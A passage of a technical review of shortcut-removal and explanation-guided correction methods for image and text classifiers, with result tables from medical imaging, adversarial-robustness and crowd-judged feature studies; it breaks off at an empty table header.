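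R(x) = a(x) ⊙ h

The entries of R add up to a(x) · h, the score that a linear classifier uses to detect the artefact. Passing them back through the network with LRP therefore gives a heatmap of how much each pixel contributes to that score, and thresholding the heatmap gives a mask.

The masks set where the penalty applies, define the region for measuring attribution on the artefact, and let the tester cut the artefact out and paste it onto clean test images. Reusing the masks saves a lot of annotation, but the correction and its evaluation then share the same mistakes. If the heatmap misses the faint end of a ruler, the penalty doesn't cover that end, the attribution score doesn't count it, and the poisoned test images don't contain it.

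### Three rounds on VGG-16

Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for the skin marker, then the band-aid, then the ruler, keeping the earlier penalties in place at each step. They used the gradient penalty and fine-tuned only the last layers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the network's predictions of a class that are correct) with recall (the share of images in that class that the network identifies).

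| Round | Artefacts penalised | Attribution on marker / band-aid / ruler | F1 with marker / band-aid / ruler pasted in | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 18.4 / 45.5 / 24.2% | 61.3 / 59.7 / 60.5% | 80.1% |
| 1 | Marker | 13.1 / 35.0 / 21.3% | 61.6 / 61.0 / 60.7% | 80.0% |
| 2 | Marker, band-aid | 12.8 / 16.8 / 16.8% | 61.5 / 63.6 / 61.1% | 79.7% |
| 3 | All three | 14.6 / 15.7 / 8.5% | 62.0 / 63.4 / 64.0% | 79.9% |

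Attribution on the band-aid and the ruler fell by about two thirds, but F1 on the corresponding poisoned images rose by less than 4 points. For the skin marker, F1 rose by 0.7 points and accuracy by 0.6 points, and the accuracy gain amounts to about 15 images if the poisoned set contains the whole test set of roughly 2,530. Skin-marker attribution rose again in round three, to above its level after round one, although the skin-marker penalty still applied. The new ruler penalty may have partly undone the earlier correction, since all three penalties act on the same last layers.

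The gains may be small because the network still uses the artefacts in a way that the attribution doesn't show, or because it has largely stopped using them and now makes mistakes when the pasted artefact covers part of the lesion. On the uncorrected network, pasting in a band-aid lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 71.5%. Nobody knows how much of that drop came from covering the lesion, and no correction can recover accuracy lost that way. Pasting a plain skin-coloured patch of the same size in the same place would help to separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report this test.

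The steady original accuracy doesn't prove that the loop preserved useful features, because the ISIC test images contain the same artefacts as the training images. This is a common problem, according to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A network that stopped using three helpful shortcuts should lose some accuracy on those images unless it also became better at classifying the lesions themselves. VGG-16 lost 0.2 points, so either the two effects cancelled out or its behaviour hardly changed. The small gains on the poisoned images make it more likely that its behaviour hardly changed.

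The audits found no new shortcuts after the three rounds. The researchers warn that new ones might appear if removing a stronger artefact required retraining more of the network.

### An inserted text and three different outcomes

To create a stronger artefact, the researchers inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma photographs, at random sizes and positions. They also made a poisoned test set with the words in every image. Each cell below gives the percentages for attribution on the text, F1 on the poisoned set and F1 on the original set.

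| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 / 7.7 / 79.0 | 37.6 / 39.0 / 82.1 | 63.9 / 38.8 / 84.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 12.0 / 39.2 / 77.7 | 16.9 / 70.4 / 79.1 | 24.6 / 65.8 / 83.3 |
| CDEP | 78.4 / 7.2 / 79.0 | 22.2 / 60.9 / 81.6 | Not tested |
| Augmentive ClArC | 75.5 / 12.5 / 76.5 | 38.4 / 52.9 / 80.5 | 65.6 / 72.4 / 81.4 |
| Projective ClArC | 76.1 / 7.6 / 78.1 | 33.6 / 38.9 / 81.8 | 62.5 / 38.7 / 84.4 |

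On VGG-16, only the gradient penalty made much difference, and it changed the heatmaps far more than the predictions, so someone checking only the heatmaps would have thought the network was repaired. Attribution on the text dropped from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on the poisoned images rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%, compared with 85.4% on the original images.

Pahde and colleagues conclude that the text signal was too strong for a network in which only the last layers could change. Deep Feature Reweighting can succeed by retraining only the last layer because it uses balanced data, whereas here every training image with text still showed a melanoma.

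On ResNet-18, the gradient penalty raised poisoned accuracy from 35.6% to 75.7% and lowered original accuracy from 89.5% to 84.8%. Losing the text as a cue can explain only part of that 4.7-point fall. The uncorrected VGG-16 scored 19.1% when every image had the text, roughly what a network would score by labelling every image melanoma. Melanomas therefore make up at most about 19% of the test images, and if a tenth of them carry the text, those images are about 2% of the test set. Even if the corrected network got all of them wrong, almost 3 points of the fall would remain unexplained. The rest is probably signal loss, because the uncorrected ResNet-18 had the same extra fine-tuning without the penalty. CDEP lowered original accuracy less, to 87.9%, but raised poisoned accuracy only to 59.4%.

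With EfficientNet, augmentive ClArC gave the best poisoned F1 in the table, 72.4%, while attribution on the text rose slightly. The researchers suggest that ClArC encourages the network to develop other strategies rather than penalising its use of an artefact. Alternatively, the text may now add a similar amount to the score of every class, so that it still receives a share of the attribution but no longer affects which class the network predicts. Together with the VGG-16 result, this means that the attribution measure failed in both directions within one experiment.

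### Hand X-rays

The lead "L" marker in the hand X-rays, which CRP found and SpRAy missed, indicates a child's age by its size. SpRAy looks for groups of images that the network treats unusually, so if most X-rays have a marker, the images with one may not stand out. A heatmap can show that the marker influenced the prediction without showing that its size was the reason. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists sensitivity to geometric transformations as something attribution methods can miss.

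Pasting in markers from other X-rays cut VGG-16's accuracy from 78.6% to 62.2%. The gradient penalty raised it only to 65.7%, although attribution on the marker dropped from 29.6% to 9.6%. Augmentive ClArC did much better on ResNet-18, raising accuracy on images with pasted markers from 66.6% to 74.4% and leaving accuracy on the original images at about 76%. This was the closest any network came to recovering from a real artefact, even though attribution on the marker fell by less than 2 points.

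The worst signal loss also occurred on the X-rays. The researchers put the "Clever Hans" text on half of the images of the youngest children and corrected VGG-16 with projective ClArC. F1 on the poisoned images rose from 16.2% to 23.5%, but F1 on the original images fell from 82.3% to 57.2%. Augmentive ClArC, which lets the network adapt through fine-tuning, raised F1 to 55.1% on the poisoned images and 84.3% on the original images.

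### When an artefact shares its direction with useful features

Bareeva and colleagues investigated why projection does so much damage. They tested Projective ClArC's assumption that images without the artefact do not vary along the artefact's direction, using a network trained on synthetic images of two classes of bird, A and B. A third of the training images of class A contained a green box and were labelled B, so the network learned to predict B whenever the box was present. Images of birds that really belonged to B also scored high on the box direction without a box, so the direction represented both the box and class B.

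Skin photographs showed the same overlap. Among images with no light reflection, those with pale skin or white patches scored high on the reflection direction, and these features may matter for the diagnosis. The researchers also measured the angle between artefact directions and the average directions of classes. In a second synthetic dataset, with ten bird classes and ten background objects as artefacts, one artefact direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a class, so removing that artefact would remove most of what distinguished the class.

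Suppressing all ten objects in every image of that dataset lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%. This is below the 10% that guessing would give, because the correction pushed clean images into the wrong classes.

Their remedy, reactive correction, applies the projection only when the network predicts a class linked to the artefact (the class condition) or a detector finds the artefact (the artefact condition). For skin photographs, predicting an ordinary mole triggers the correction for band-aids and skin markers, and predicting benign keratosis triggers it for skin markers and reflections. This targets the most dangerous error, classifying a cancer as benign because of a band-aid. The detectors, linear classifiers on the internal activations, were right on 92% to 100% of held-out skin images. The researchers also tested both conditions together.

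| Network | When the correction applies | Clean images | Images with real artefacts | Reflection pasted on every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Never | 79.5% | 78.6% | 20.1% |
| VGG-16 | Always | 63.8% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
| VGG-16 | Class condition | 78.2% | 78.6% | 47.7% |
| VGG-16 | Both conditions | 79.2% | 83.9% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Never | 83.3% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Always | 61.0% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
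| ResNet-18 | Class condition | 83.3% | 80.4% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Both conditions | 83.0% | 80.4% | 50.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Never | 85.3% | 83.9% | 57.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Always | 51.5% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Class condition | 78.6% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Both conditions | 84.4% | 58.9% | 63.0% |

Correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. EfficientNet's F1 score on those images was 8.5%. A network that gave every image the same label and was right on 51.5% of them would get the same score, which is the average of an F1 of 68% for that class and 0% for the other seven. The correction seems to have left EfficientNet unable to tell lesions apart.

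Adding conditions restored most of the accuracy on clean images, but this is largely expected by design, because most clean images no longer receive the correction. A stricter condition can also leave images with the artefact uncorrected. On VGG-16, requiring both conditions preserved accuracy on clean images best, but it raised accuracy on images with a pasted reflection only from 20.1% to 27.4%, whereas correcting every image raised it to 56.8%. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should.

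Images that do receive the correction can still be misclassified. EfficientNet's accuracy on images with real artefacts fell from 83.9% to about 60% under every version of the correction. The scores for these images are all multiples of 1/56, so there are probably 56 of them, of which the network got 47 right before the correction and 33 or 34 after it. Some of the drop may come from losing the shortcut, since a band-aid does indicate a benign lesion in this archive. But a network that had lost only the shortcut should do about as well on these images as on clean ones, where it scored 84.4%, unless lesions beside artefacts are harder to classify. More probably, the projection removed useful features along with the artefact. Patients with a band-aid beside a melanoma, whom the correction is meant to help, are also the most exposed to this damage.

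### Four medical datasets and a transformer

The 2025 extension by Pahde and colleagues covers four datasets: the ISIC photographs, 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir), 28,878 chest X-rays (a subset of CheXpert) and 21,837 electrocardiograms (PTB-XL). For the images, they used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

The audits found real artefacts, including insertion tubes in the endoscopy images and pacemakers in the chest X-rays. However, the correction results are all for artefacts that the researchers inserted into one class: a black microscope circle on 20% of melanomas, a timestamp on 10% of diseased endoscopy images, extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart, and static in half of the electrocardiograms with a thickened left ventricle. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each artefact was, but they didn't have to make the hardest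 judgement, which is whether a real artefact is also a useful cue. In the dataset, pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. If that is also true elsewhere, a network that can't use them may do worse in an ordinary hospital.

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images, followed by its accuracy with the artefact inserted into every class.

| Correction | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
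|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 28% | 97 / 62% | 81 / 44% |
| Gradient penalty on the input | 84 / 51% | 97 / 82% | Not applicable |
| Gradient penalty along the CAV | 86 / 76% | 97 / 96% | 82 / 79% |
| Projective ClArC, always | 82 / 59% | 83 / 92% | 72 / 76% |
| Projective ClArC, reactive | 87 / 60% | 97 / 92% | 81 / 76% |

The method in the third row, RR-ClArC, adds the penalty

(∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)²

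to the training objective, where f is the part of the network above the chosen layer and ∇ₐf is the gradient of its output with respect to the activations. It penalises the network for changing its output when the activations move along the artefact's direction. Like the other versions of ClArC, it can also handle brightness. On all three datasets, ResNet-50 kept its clean accuracy to within a point and recovered most or nearly all of what the artefact had cost it. These are the best results in this group of studies, though they concern artefacts whose position, frequency and appearance the researchers controlled.

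No method was best on every network. With VGG-16, the input-gradient penalty reached 73% accuracy on images with the black circle, and RR-ClArC reached 64%. Applying projective ClArC to every image cut VGG-16's clean accuracy on the skin photographs from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%. These results confirm the earlier findings on collateral damage.

RR-ClArC helped the vision transformer only slightly. The model's sensitivity to the black circle, measured as the gradient along the CAV, fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy with the circle present rose only from 27% to 31%. The network must have been using the circle through something other than the direction that the penalty suppressed. The input gradient penalty raised accuracy with the circle present to 59%, but lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 77%.

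In the electrocardiograms, average accuracy barely reflected the fault. Inserting the static into every recording lowered it only from 96% to 94%, but the network then wrongly diagnosed a thickened ventricle in 43% of patients without one, up from 0%. Because accuracy was averaged over 23 conditions, a 43-point error in one lowered it by only about 2 points. Projective ClArC reduced the false positive rate to 2%, RR-ClArC to 9%, and the input gradient penalty only to 32%. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96% with all three methods.

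The researchers also tested how well the software can find affected images. They scored each image by its projection onto the CAV, hᵀa(x), and showed the highest-scoring ones to a person. For pacemakers, the average precision of this ranking (1 if every pacemaker image comes before every other image) was 0.87 with a CAV in the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 0.16 with one in the fourth. Ranking by the best single unit in the tenth layer gave 0.52. Some of the highest-scoring images without an artefact label contained a ruler or a pacemaker that earlier annotators had missed, so a test set may contain artefacts even if none are labelled.

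Imprecise masks worked as well as exact ones on VGG-16 but worse on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, the gradient penalty reached 73% both with exact masks and with automatic masks that traced mainly the edge of the black circle. Apparently, it was enough to cover the part that the network uses. On ResNet-50, the penalty reached 43% with the automatic masks and 51% with the exact ones.

### A shortcut that is part of the evidence

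Some medical shortcuts can't be separated from the evidence. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) cut large microscope images into small squares and labelled a square as tumour if it contained at least one tumour pixel. Tumour squares tended to be full of tissue, while most of the others were nearly empty background. The amount of tissue therefore predicted the label, but masking the tissue would also hide the tumour.

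They rebalanced the training instead. Their method, GERNE, computes one gradient g_b on a batch with the usual correlation and another, g_lb, on a more balanced batch, then updates the network with

g = g_lb + β(g_lb − g_b)

where β sets how far the update goes beyond the balanced gradient, away from the biased one. They divided the squares into groups by label and by whether tissue covered at least 10% of the area. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.5% to 80.9%, and accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 92.3% to 90.9%. With a cut-off of 3%, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.5% to 76.4% and average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.6%.

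Selecting the standard model by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, instead of average accuracy, had an even larger effect. It had already raised the model's worst-group score from 63.8% to 73.5% at the first cut-off and from 48.9% to 69.5% at the second. Some errors in the worst group may also have little to do with the shortcut. Tumour squares with little tissue often lie on the tumour's edge, and a few tumour pixels are hard to recognise whatever features the network uses.

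## Adversarial-attack experiments

The artefacts in the medical studies were in the images by accident, or because researchers pasted them in for a test. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one in a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

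The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), usually the stronger attack, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and keeps the total change to every value within ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

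Such small changes work because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.01 moves the score by about 3, although each change moves it by at most 0.001. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If many of those weights apply to pixels unrelated to the object, suppressing them should weaken the attack with little loss of accuracy.

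Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, credit Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with a 2018 method that makes networks harder to attack by penalising large input gradients. The method doesn't require anyone to identify spurious features, so a gradient penalty may improve robustness even if the wrong features are flagged.

### A loop guided by LIME

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, used the whole loop as a defence against attacks. It has six steps:

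1. Train a ResNet-18 network in the standard way.
2. Run LIME to get a score βⱼ for each input feature j.
3. Flag a feature for any of three reasons. It is irrelevant if its LIME score is high but a second network, a ResNet-50, doesn't rely on it. It is too sensitive if its gradient is large and the ResNet-50 again gives it no importance. It is unstable if its LIME score varies widely across altered copies of the image.
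4. Set the flagged features to zero.
5. Retrain the network with the objective below.
6. Run LIME again, update the flags and repeat, until accuracy under attack levels off or the attribution maps settle on relevant regions.

The training objective is

L = L_task + α · L_adv + λ · L_reg

where L_task is the ordinary classification error, L_adv is the error on FGSM examples with their correct labels, and L_reg is the average squared gradient over the flagged features. Training on attacked images in this way is called adversarial training.

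The table shows accuracy under attack. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, and CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. The CIFAR-10-C figures are averages over 12 of its 19 corruption types.

| Test images | Attack | ε | Baseline | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
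| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR-10-C | FGSM | 0.01 | 70.30% | 87.15% |
| CIFAR-10-C | PGD | 0.01 | 50.47% | 84.81% |
| CIFAR-10-C | PGD | 0.03 | 1.79% | 60.44% |

These are large gains, but the refined network was trained with masked images, a gradient penalty and FGSM examples, while the baseline had none of these. Adversarial training is an established defence by itself, so the comparison can't show how much, if anything, the masks contributed. The paper's conclusion refers to ablation studies, but the paper doesn't report any.

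### What the 2024 version adds

Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, described an earlier form of the loop, which also used adversarial training and also lacked ablations. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 87% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from about 61% to 55% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the loss to the gradient penalty and the adversarial training, which push the network towards more robust features. Masking could also have caused some of the loss, but only an ablation could show how much. The 2026 paper claims little loss of clean accuracy but gives no figures.

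For CIFAR-10, the two papers report the same attack results to two decimal places, so they probably describe the same experiment. But the 2024 paper doesn't describe a reference network. It calls a feature irrelevant if it has a high LIME score and no bearing on the task, without explaining how the software determines whether a feature bears on the task. It's therefore unclear whether the ResNet-50 was used to produce the published CIFAR-10 results. For CIFAR-100 under PGD at 0.01, the 2024 paper reports a rise from 27.61% to 41.41%, while the 2026 paper reports a rise from 23.06% to 41.96%.

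The 2024 procedure also pools the flags from all images into one set of pixel positions. Objects in CIFAR-10 appear in different places, so a position that shows grass in one photograph may show a horse's head in another. As written, the procedure would mask the same positions in both. It also computes the LIME scores on test images, which lets the test set influence training. The 2026 algorithm uses the training data instead.

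The results on corrupted images are hard to believe as they stand. Corruption normally makes images harder to classify, but under the same FGSM attack the refined network scored 87.15% on corrupted images and 72.59% on clean ones. The baseline also scored higher on corrupted images, at 70.30% compared with 54.29% on clean ones. The 2024 paper's results are stranger, because an attack that works shouldn't raise accuracy. Its refined network levels off at around 70% on unattacked corrupted images, but under PGD it scores 90.72% on brightness-altered images and 89.32% on speckled ones.

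The first oddity may have arisen because the networks in the corrupted-image tests had trained on corrupted images, as they did in the 2025 study by Wang, Uddin and colleagues. The researchers drew 90,000 training images and 20,000 test images from the 950,000 in CIFAR-10-C, which contains 95 altered versions of each of 10,000 photographs. Unless they first divided the photographs between the training and test sets, training would have included about nine versions of each photograph, and nearly every test image would have been a new version of a photograph used in training. That would explain high scores on corrupted images, but not why scores were higher under attack than without one.

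### Masking without adversarial training

The 2025 study is the closest thing to a test of masking alone, because it used neither adversarial training nor a gradient penalty. Wang, Uddin and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network, masked its training images with the help of Grad-CAM, and retrained it. They tried three kinds of mask:

- A binary mask keeps the regions that a ResNet-50 relies on and blacks out everything else.
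- A blurred mask keeps the same regions sharp and blurs the rest.
- A difference mask dims the regions that the original network relies on more than the ResNet-50 does.

The difference mask comes closest to flagging features that a reference network doesn't support. With H for a heatmap, it is

M = 1 − normalised max(H_baseline − H_ResNet, 0)

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, difference masking raised FGSM accuracy from 28.26% to 30.37% but lowered PGD accuracy from 8.91% to 8.26%. From ε = 0.02 upwards, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% both with and without masking. The LIME-guided loop gained 18 points under FGSM and 27 under PGD at ε = 0.01, which suggests that most of its gain came from adversarial training or the gradient penalty. However, the two experiments used different networks and attribution methods, and the difference masks removed little from each image.

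The researchers report that blurred masks gave the biggest improvement under PGD. At ε = 0.10, the network with blurred masks scored 9.89% and the baseline 0%. But the masked network scored only 10.06% at ε = 0.01, and it stayed within about a point of 10% at every strength in between. On CIFAR-100 it stayed near 1%. Guessing would score 10% with ten classes and 1% with 100. A successful attack pushes accuracy below chance, as it did with the baseline, and a stronger attack should do more damage. Flat scores at chance level suggest that the network's predictions no longer depended on the image's content, or that the attack wasn't working properly. On corrupted images at ε = 0.01, the blurred masks lowered accuracy from 12.66% to 8.83%.

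Binary masks improved accuracy against FGSM attacks of every strength tested, but against only weak PGD attacks. The paper shows learning curves for the masked datasets but doesn't compare the networks on unattacked images, so the results don't show whether masking also removed useful cues.

### The flag rule and the bound

In the 2026 paper, the text requires a check against the ResNet-50, but the printed rule leaves it out:

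flag feature j if |βⱼ| > τ, or |∂f/∂xⱼ| > ε, or Var(βⱼ) > δ

Here τ, ε and δ are thresholds, and this ε is unrelated to attack strength. As written, the rule flags anything the classifier relies on heavily, including a cat's face. MaskTune deliberately masks such features, but calls them influential rather than spurious.

The added check doesn't establish which features are relevant. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were also better at classifying images from their backgrounds alone, so an accurate reference network may well support a shortcut. It may also fail to support a genuine cue that it never learned.

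The paper also offers a mathematical argument that suppression improves robustness. It claims that the smallest change that can alter the prediction is at least

min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇ₓf_y(x) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

where f_y is the score of the correct class, f_j that of another class, and m is 1 at flagged positions and 0 elsewhere. The numerator is the lead that an attacker has to overcome. The denominator measures how fast the score changes with the input, but it leaves out the flagged features, on the assumption that their gradients are small.

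Many small gradients can add up to a large total. Suppose that the correct class leads by 0.02, that only its score depends on the input, and that the attacker may change every value by the same amount. The absolute gradients of the unflagged features add up to 1. So do those of a thousand flagged features with gradients of 0.001 each. By the formula, the prediction is safe against changes of up to 0.02, but changing every value by 0.01 is enough to erase the lead.

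Each additional flag shrinks the formula's denominator, so flagging every pixel would imply unlimited robustness without any change to the network. The loop masks the flagged inputs during training but not at test time, when an attacker could use them. Leaving their terms out of the formula would make sense if they stayed masked at test time.

Two further assumptions weaken the argument. The proof assumes that flagged features have low attributions and gradients, but the flag rule selects features with high ones. A successful penalty might lower them, but the paper doesn't measure whether it does. The derivation also treats the network as linear around each image, but a real network's gradient can change within the range of the attack. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect suppression to help, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

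### Predictive features that people can't see

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues describe the features that attackers exploit as brittle and non-semantic, meaning that a person would not recognise them as anything in the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such features also predict the label on new images, so a classifier may lose accuracy without them.

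They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Part of their theory concerns a classifier that separates two bell-shaped distributions. In a small example of this kind, feature A averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two features vary independently for a given label. B's signal is faint but reliable, and the best classifier gives it 40 times the weight of A. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can move B from one class's average to the other's.

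| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| A only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Masking B is an excellent defence here, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by over 14 points. Ilyas and colleagues also prove that adversarial training in this setting makes the classifier rely less on features like B, even if no one has flagged them. If real networks behave similarly, adversarial training already does much of what the masks in the LIME-guided loop are meant to do.

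To test the idea on photographs, they made training sets in which only non-robust features matched the assigned label. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
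|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog gets the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned the visible shape of a dog would mislabel every dog in the test set. The trained classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so the imperceptible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

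In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attacks. When they used an ordinary network to select the features, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. An ordinary ResNet-50 may therefore be the wrong reference network for an adversarial defence, because it is likely to select features that attackers exploit.

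### Replies and later work

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of the responses that the journal *Distill* invited from other researchers. It reports that the main results held up, and that two of the researchers who reproduced them had started out sceptical. Researchers still disagreed about what the results meant.

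In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had also strengthened faint robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features scored 23.5% after training on the images with random labels, so leakage explains part of the random-label result. Goh compares this score with a total accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, which would make leakage's share larger. With fixed wrong labels, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the more striking fixed-label result.

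Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learned nothing about real images. Some weaknesses are therefore faults of a particular network, and suppressing them should not remove useful signal. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and say they never claimed that useful features were the only cause of adversarial examples.

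Goh's other reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes "contaminated" features, which mix a useful robust component with a useless fragile one. Deleting such a feature would also remove its useful component, which a method that could separate the two would keep.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extends the work of Ilyas and colleagues and describes robust and non-robust features as entangled within networks, which would make it hard to suppress only one kind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.

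### "Non-semantic" and "uninformative" are different judgements

A feature is non-semantic if people see no meaning in it, and uninformative if it doesn't help to predict the label. A person can judge from a heatmap whether a feature is non-semantic, but only data can show whether it is uninformative. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-semantic features because their perception isn't sharp enough, or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. A loop that treats non-semantic features as uninformative will sometimes remove useful signal and record the removal as a repair.

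Patterns that cover the whole image are also poorly suited to masking, for the same reason as the camera effects that MaskTune can't handle.

An informative feature can still be a shortcut, and the CIFAR-10 test photographs can't rule that out, because they come from the same collection as the training photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs. Its labels could pass this association on to a new classifier, which would then do better than guessing on the test set. The relabelling experiment shows that invisible features can be informative within a dataset, but it doesn't show whether they remain informative in a new setting.

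### An experiment that would isolate masking

Researchers could separate the effect of the masks from that of adversarial training by training three versions of the same network. The first would get adversarial training alone, the second would also get random masks, and the third would get adversarial training with masks over the flagged features. The random masks should match the flagged-feature masks in size and shape, and all three networks should have the same starting weights, number of training steps and attack strength. The gradient penalty should be off at first because it also depends on the flags. Researchers could then test it separately, on flagged features and on random ones.

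If adversarial training alone does as well as adversarial training with flagged masks, the masks add nothing. If random masks help as much as flagged ones, the benefit comes from hiding any part of the image. Only an advantage of flagged over random masks would show that flagging had identified features worth masking. Measuring clean accuracy on photographs from the original collection and from a different source would show whether masking does harm. If the flagged version falls behind the other two on both, its masks have probably removed features that were useful beyond the dataset.

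## Text studies in which people or models judge the features

An audit can show that a feature influences a classifier, but someone still has to decide whether the feature is relevant. Researchers can test this decision more directly with text than with images, by showing people the phrases that activate a feature, disabling the features those people reject, and measuring how accuracy changes.

### Crowd workers and word clouds

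In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked crowd workers to judge the features of convolutional text classifiers. Each classifier converts a text into 30 features, which are numbers that its last layer combines into a prediction. Each feature responds to phrases of two, three or four words. A word cloud for each feature shows the phrases from the training data that activate it, with those that activate it most strongly in the largest type.

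Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk look at each cloud and choose the class it suggests, or say that it could be either. If the majority's choice isn't the class that the last layer uses the feature for, the researchers disable the feature and fine-tune the last layer on the original training data. The prediction becomes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f holds the 30 features, W and b are the last layer's parameters, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Q is a mask with zeros in the columns of the disabled features, and it stays in place at test time.

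The researchers first tested whether workers could judge the features. They trained deliberately weak classifiers on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 100 Amazon product reviews, ranked the features by the workers' average rating, and disabled them ten at a time. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the classes and three training runs. The last column is for a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence.

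| Features disabled | Yelp, convolutional | Amazon, convolutional | Yelp, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Ten rated highest | 67.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Ten in the middle | 71.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Ten rated lowest | 74.3% | 82.1% | 79.3% |

For the convolutional networks, the higher workers rated the features, the more performance fell when those features were disabled. But the ten lowest-rated Amazon features still held a little useful information, and disabling the lowest-rated Yelp features improved performance by less than the variation between runs.

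The ratings were little use for the recurrent network, where removing the ten best-rated features barely reduced performance. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds didn't accurately show what recurrent features do. Because people judge features only through the explanations they see, a misleading explanation leads even careful raters to flag the wrong ones.

The paper does not report how often the ten workers agreed. One Yelp feature averaged 2.0, the maximum rating, so all ten must have given it that rating. Another averaged −0.7 because some workers read its phrases as positive while the classifier used it as evidence for a negative review.

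### When the workers' choices increased bias

The second experiment looked at gender bias in two classifiers, one that identifies surgeons and nurses from short biographies and one that detects abusive messages. The researchers told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. Each bias measure in the table is the absolute difference between the overall error rate and the error rate on texts that mention men, plus the same difference for texts that mention women.

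| Task | Who judged | Features disabled (of 30) | F1 | False-positive bias | False-negative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
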